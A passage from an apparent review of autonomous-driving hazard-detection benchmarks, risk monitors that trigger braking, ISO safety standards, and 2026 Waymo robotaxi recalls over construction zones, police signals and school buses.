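These scores are poor, but the main results don't include a UR for the unedited scenes, which would show how often the planner's original path crossed the place where the hazard was later inserted. If ST-P3's original paths missed that place in 22% of scenes, it could have got the same UR without reacting to any hazard. If they crossed it in every scene, the hazard led ST-P3 to choose a safer path in 22% of them.

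Luo and colleagues measure how far each path shifts after the edit. The average shift ranges from 1.25 for DrivoR to 2.20 for Impromptu VLA, presumably in metres, so the planners do respond to the changed images. But a large shift can go in the wrong direction, and despite its larger shift, Impromptu VLA has a slightly higher UR than ST-P3.

The test also leaves the vehicle's recorded movement unchanged. If the original driver approached an empty lane at a steady speed, the planner receives that speed history with the image of a blocked lane. This is realistic for a pedestrian who suddenly steps out, but less so for a hazard that would have been visible for several seconds.

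The benchmark isn't closed-loop, so a planner can't correct its path as it gets closer. Editing artefacts could also affect the planner's response. Most importantly for edge-case detection, the benchmark doesn't measure whether a detector would have raised an alarm.

An additional experiment comes closer to answering that question. One vision-language model looked for hazards and passed a short warning to another, which chose between five strategies, such as slowing down or stopping. The share of acceptable choices rose from 51.86% to 70.71%, and the share that were not cautious enough fell from 45.53% to 29.18%. However, the second model did not drive a vehicle, and the published scores don't show how often the warnings caused needless caution in ordinary scenes.

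### Detecting a hazard without braking for it

Comparing each hazard with a matched normal scene solves the baseline problem. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same location. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses Fail2Drive's software to create pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a stationary obstacle blocks the lane.

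One study tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that describes its reasoning before it plans a path. A simple classifier using the model's internal image features distinguished scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUROC of 0.998, yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths went through the obstacle. When the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, every planned path entered the space it occupied. Many of those paths included braking, but too late.

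The researchers tested whether the model would correct itself while driving by placing a stationary car 40 metres ahead in simulations built from real recordings. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four of the 24 scenes to about four in five. Gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared, would still have been enough to avoid a collision when the stationary car was 8 to 24 metres away.

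The model's planned speed depended mainly on the vehicle's past speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. An obstacle detector using this model's image features could therefore score nearly perfectly without making the vehicle any safer.

Detection did help once it directly influenced the planned path. Cercola and colleagues added a calculation that pushes the path away from the obstacle. They tested it in 24 closed-loop scenes where the model had to brake for a stopped car. The model hit the car in 13 scenes without the calculation and in none with it. The test gave the system the obstacle's exact position, which a real vehicle would have to estimate.

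When the system estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own features, the share of paths entering the obstacle at new simulated locations fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. With exact positions, the share was 6.0%. The system didn't measurably change progress on matched empty roads, so the reduction didn't come from braking everywhere. The researchers leave open whether it would recognise hazards as reliably outside this kind of simulation.

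### Detectors that can stop the car

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected monitors to a planner and measured the change in collisions. Their RiskMonitor predicts whether the planned path will come too close to another road user, so it is meant to detect danger rather than unfamiliarity.

RiskMonitor-T uses the planner's internal features. RiskMonitor-G also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path. The researchers compared both with a simple rule that raises an alarm if the planned path comes too close to another road user's predicted path.

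The first test of the monitors used nuScenes recordings and counted a run of consecutive alarms as one event. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. A passenger would probably find even one false alarm every two minutes unbearable.

The test recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. A monitor with no false alarms in that time could still have a true rate of up to 3.6 an hour, using the same 95% limit as for clips without missed cases.

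The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous situations from real recordings. When a monitor raised an alarm, the car braked to a standstill. The table shows AUROC and collision rates with UniAD as the planner.

| Monitor | AUROC | All collisions | Stationary obstacle | Frontal | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.9% | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% |
| Simple rule | 79.8% | 33.3% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
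| RiskMonitor-T | 77.6% | 26.5% | 6.0% | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 87.2% | 23.7% | 0.6% | 55.6% | 14.8% |

All three monitors prevented many collisions, which is direct evidence that detection can help, but AUROC didn't predict how much each one would help. RiskMonitor-T led to fewer collisions than the simple rule, although its AUROC was slightly lower (the difference isn't statistically significant). It also did better than RiskMonitor-G in frontal encounters, despite an AUROC almost ten points lower. One possible reason is that AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes early enough to brake.

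Every situation in this test was dangerous, so the test didn't penalize needless braking. A device that stopped the car at the start of every run would also have prevented many collisions. So we can't tell from the results whether the monitors would make ordinary driving safer, and Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their system is ready for real roads.

The monitors also depend partly on what the planner detects. In the nuScenes test, 11% to 21% of predicted collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. With the threshold set for 10% false positives, RiskMonitor-T found a smaller share of these collisions than of those with detected objects. A separate detector of unknown objects might help, but this study didn't test one.

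*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts both missed and needless braking. Its closed-loop experiment compares ways of choosing which parts of an image a detector should process, using 155 simulated routes with three versions of the traffic. The paper also separates preventable collisions from the rest. A collision counts as preventable if it isn't a side or rear impact and the need to brake arose at least this long before contact:

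time = speed / (6 m/s²) + 0.4 seconds

At 50 kilometres an hour, this is 2.7 seconds. Braking could not have prevented most collisions on these routes, so a detector could work well and hardly change the total. The paper describes the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

A system can also improve and still be far from safe. *GuardAD* (2026) adds a safety check to a driving system based on a language model. In closed-loop simulation, the share of successful routes rose from 8.46% to 12.32%, a relative gain of 46%, but the vehicle still failed on about seven out of eight routes.

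### What safety standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a person in unusual clothing. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't set a minimum recall or average precision for a detector.

A benchmark score can provide only part of this evidence. In simplified form, the risk from one kind of situation is:

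harmful events per kilometre = encounters per kilometre × chance that the vehicle fails × chance that a failure causes harm

A detector's miss rate affects the second factor but doesn't determine it. The planner may handle a situation that the detector missed or, like Alpamayo-1.5, fail in one that is easy to detect. Estimating the other two factors requires driving data and an analysis of the consequences.

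Rahmani and colleagues base part of their ranking on the risk assessment in ISO 26262, an older standard that deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. They also mention ISO/TS 5083, a newer document with principles for the safety and transparency of AI systems in vehicles. If developers can see why a monitor raised an alarm, they can check that reason against safety requirements. This could be a reason to choose a simpler detector, even if its score is slightly lower.

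Rahmani and colleagues note that testing requirements differ between Europe, the United States and China, and that many certification rules were written for software that behaves predictably. They add that nobody can test every situation, so developers need to estimate the risk from those they haven't tested. Developers can't estimate that risk from a high score on a few hundred photographs.

### Robotaxi incidents in 2026

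Waymo's robotaxis have recently had problems that the benchmarks hardly cover. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such recalls usually involve a software update.

In November, California barred Waymo's vehicles from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state's motor vehicle department, three vehicles had entered closed construction areas on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

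*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that two further recalls followed within days, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other places where people direct traffic by hand. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

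An unknown-object detector could work perfectly and still not make driving safer. Cityscapes has no class for traffic cones, so the detector might flag every cone without recognising that a row of them closes the lane. A police officer belongs to the known class "person", but the car can't learn from that label what the officer's raised hand means.

Collision-based measures would also miss much of this. Waymo said nobody had reported collisions or injuries connected to the closed-lane problem. A vehicle alone in a closed lane can have an infinite time-to-collision until it reaches a worker or a trench.

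Finding a problem doesn't necessarily solve it. After Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, the company updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles. The violations continued, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA is now investigating whether the 2025 fix worked.

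According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Violations therefore continued after engineers had identified the situation and tried to design for it. The period after the fix lasted almost a year, so we can't tell from this whether violations became less frequent per kilometre.

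Waymo already uses separate software to check its vehicles' decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard system that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block unsafe ones. Another system, the Waymo Critic, looks for undesirable behaviour in simulations and in millions of miles of driving each week. Waymo says it also uses closed-loop simulation because it is impossible to find every edge case on the road.

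The public reports don't show whether the vehicles failed to recognise the closures and signals, misunderstood them or chose the wrong response. Each explanation would need a different test. For a closed lane, a benchmark could label where the vehicle may drive, check whether the software recognises the closure from far enough away, and then let it drive the scene in simulation. The benchmark would also need matched scenes in which cones stand beside an open lane, so that a vehicle couldn't get a good score by stopping at every cone.
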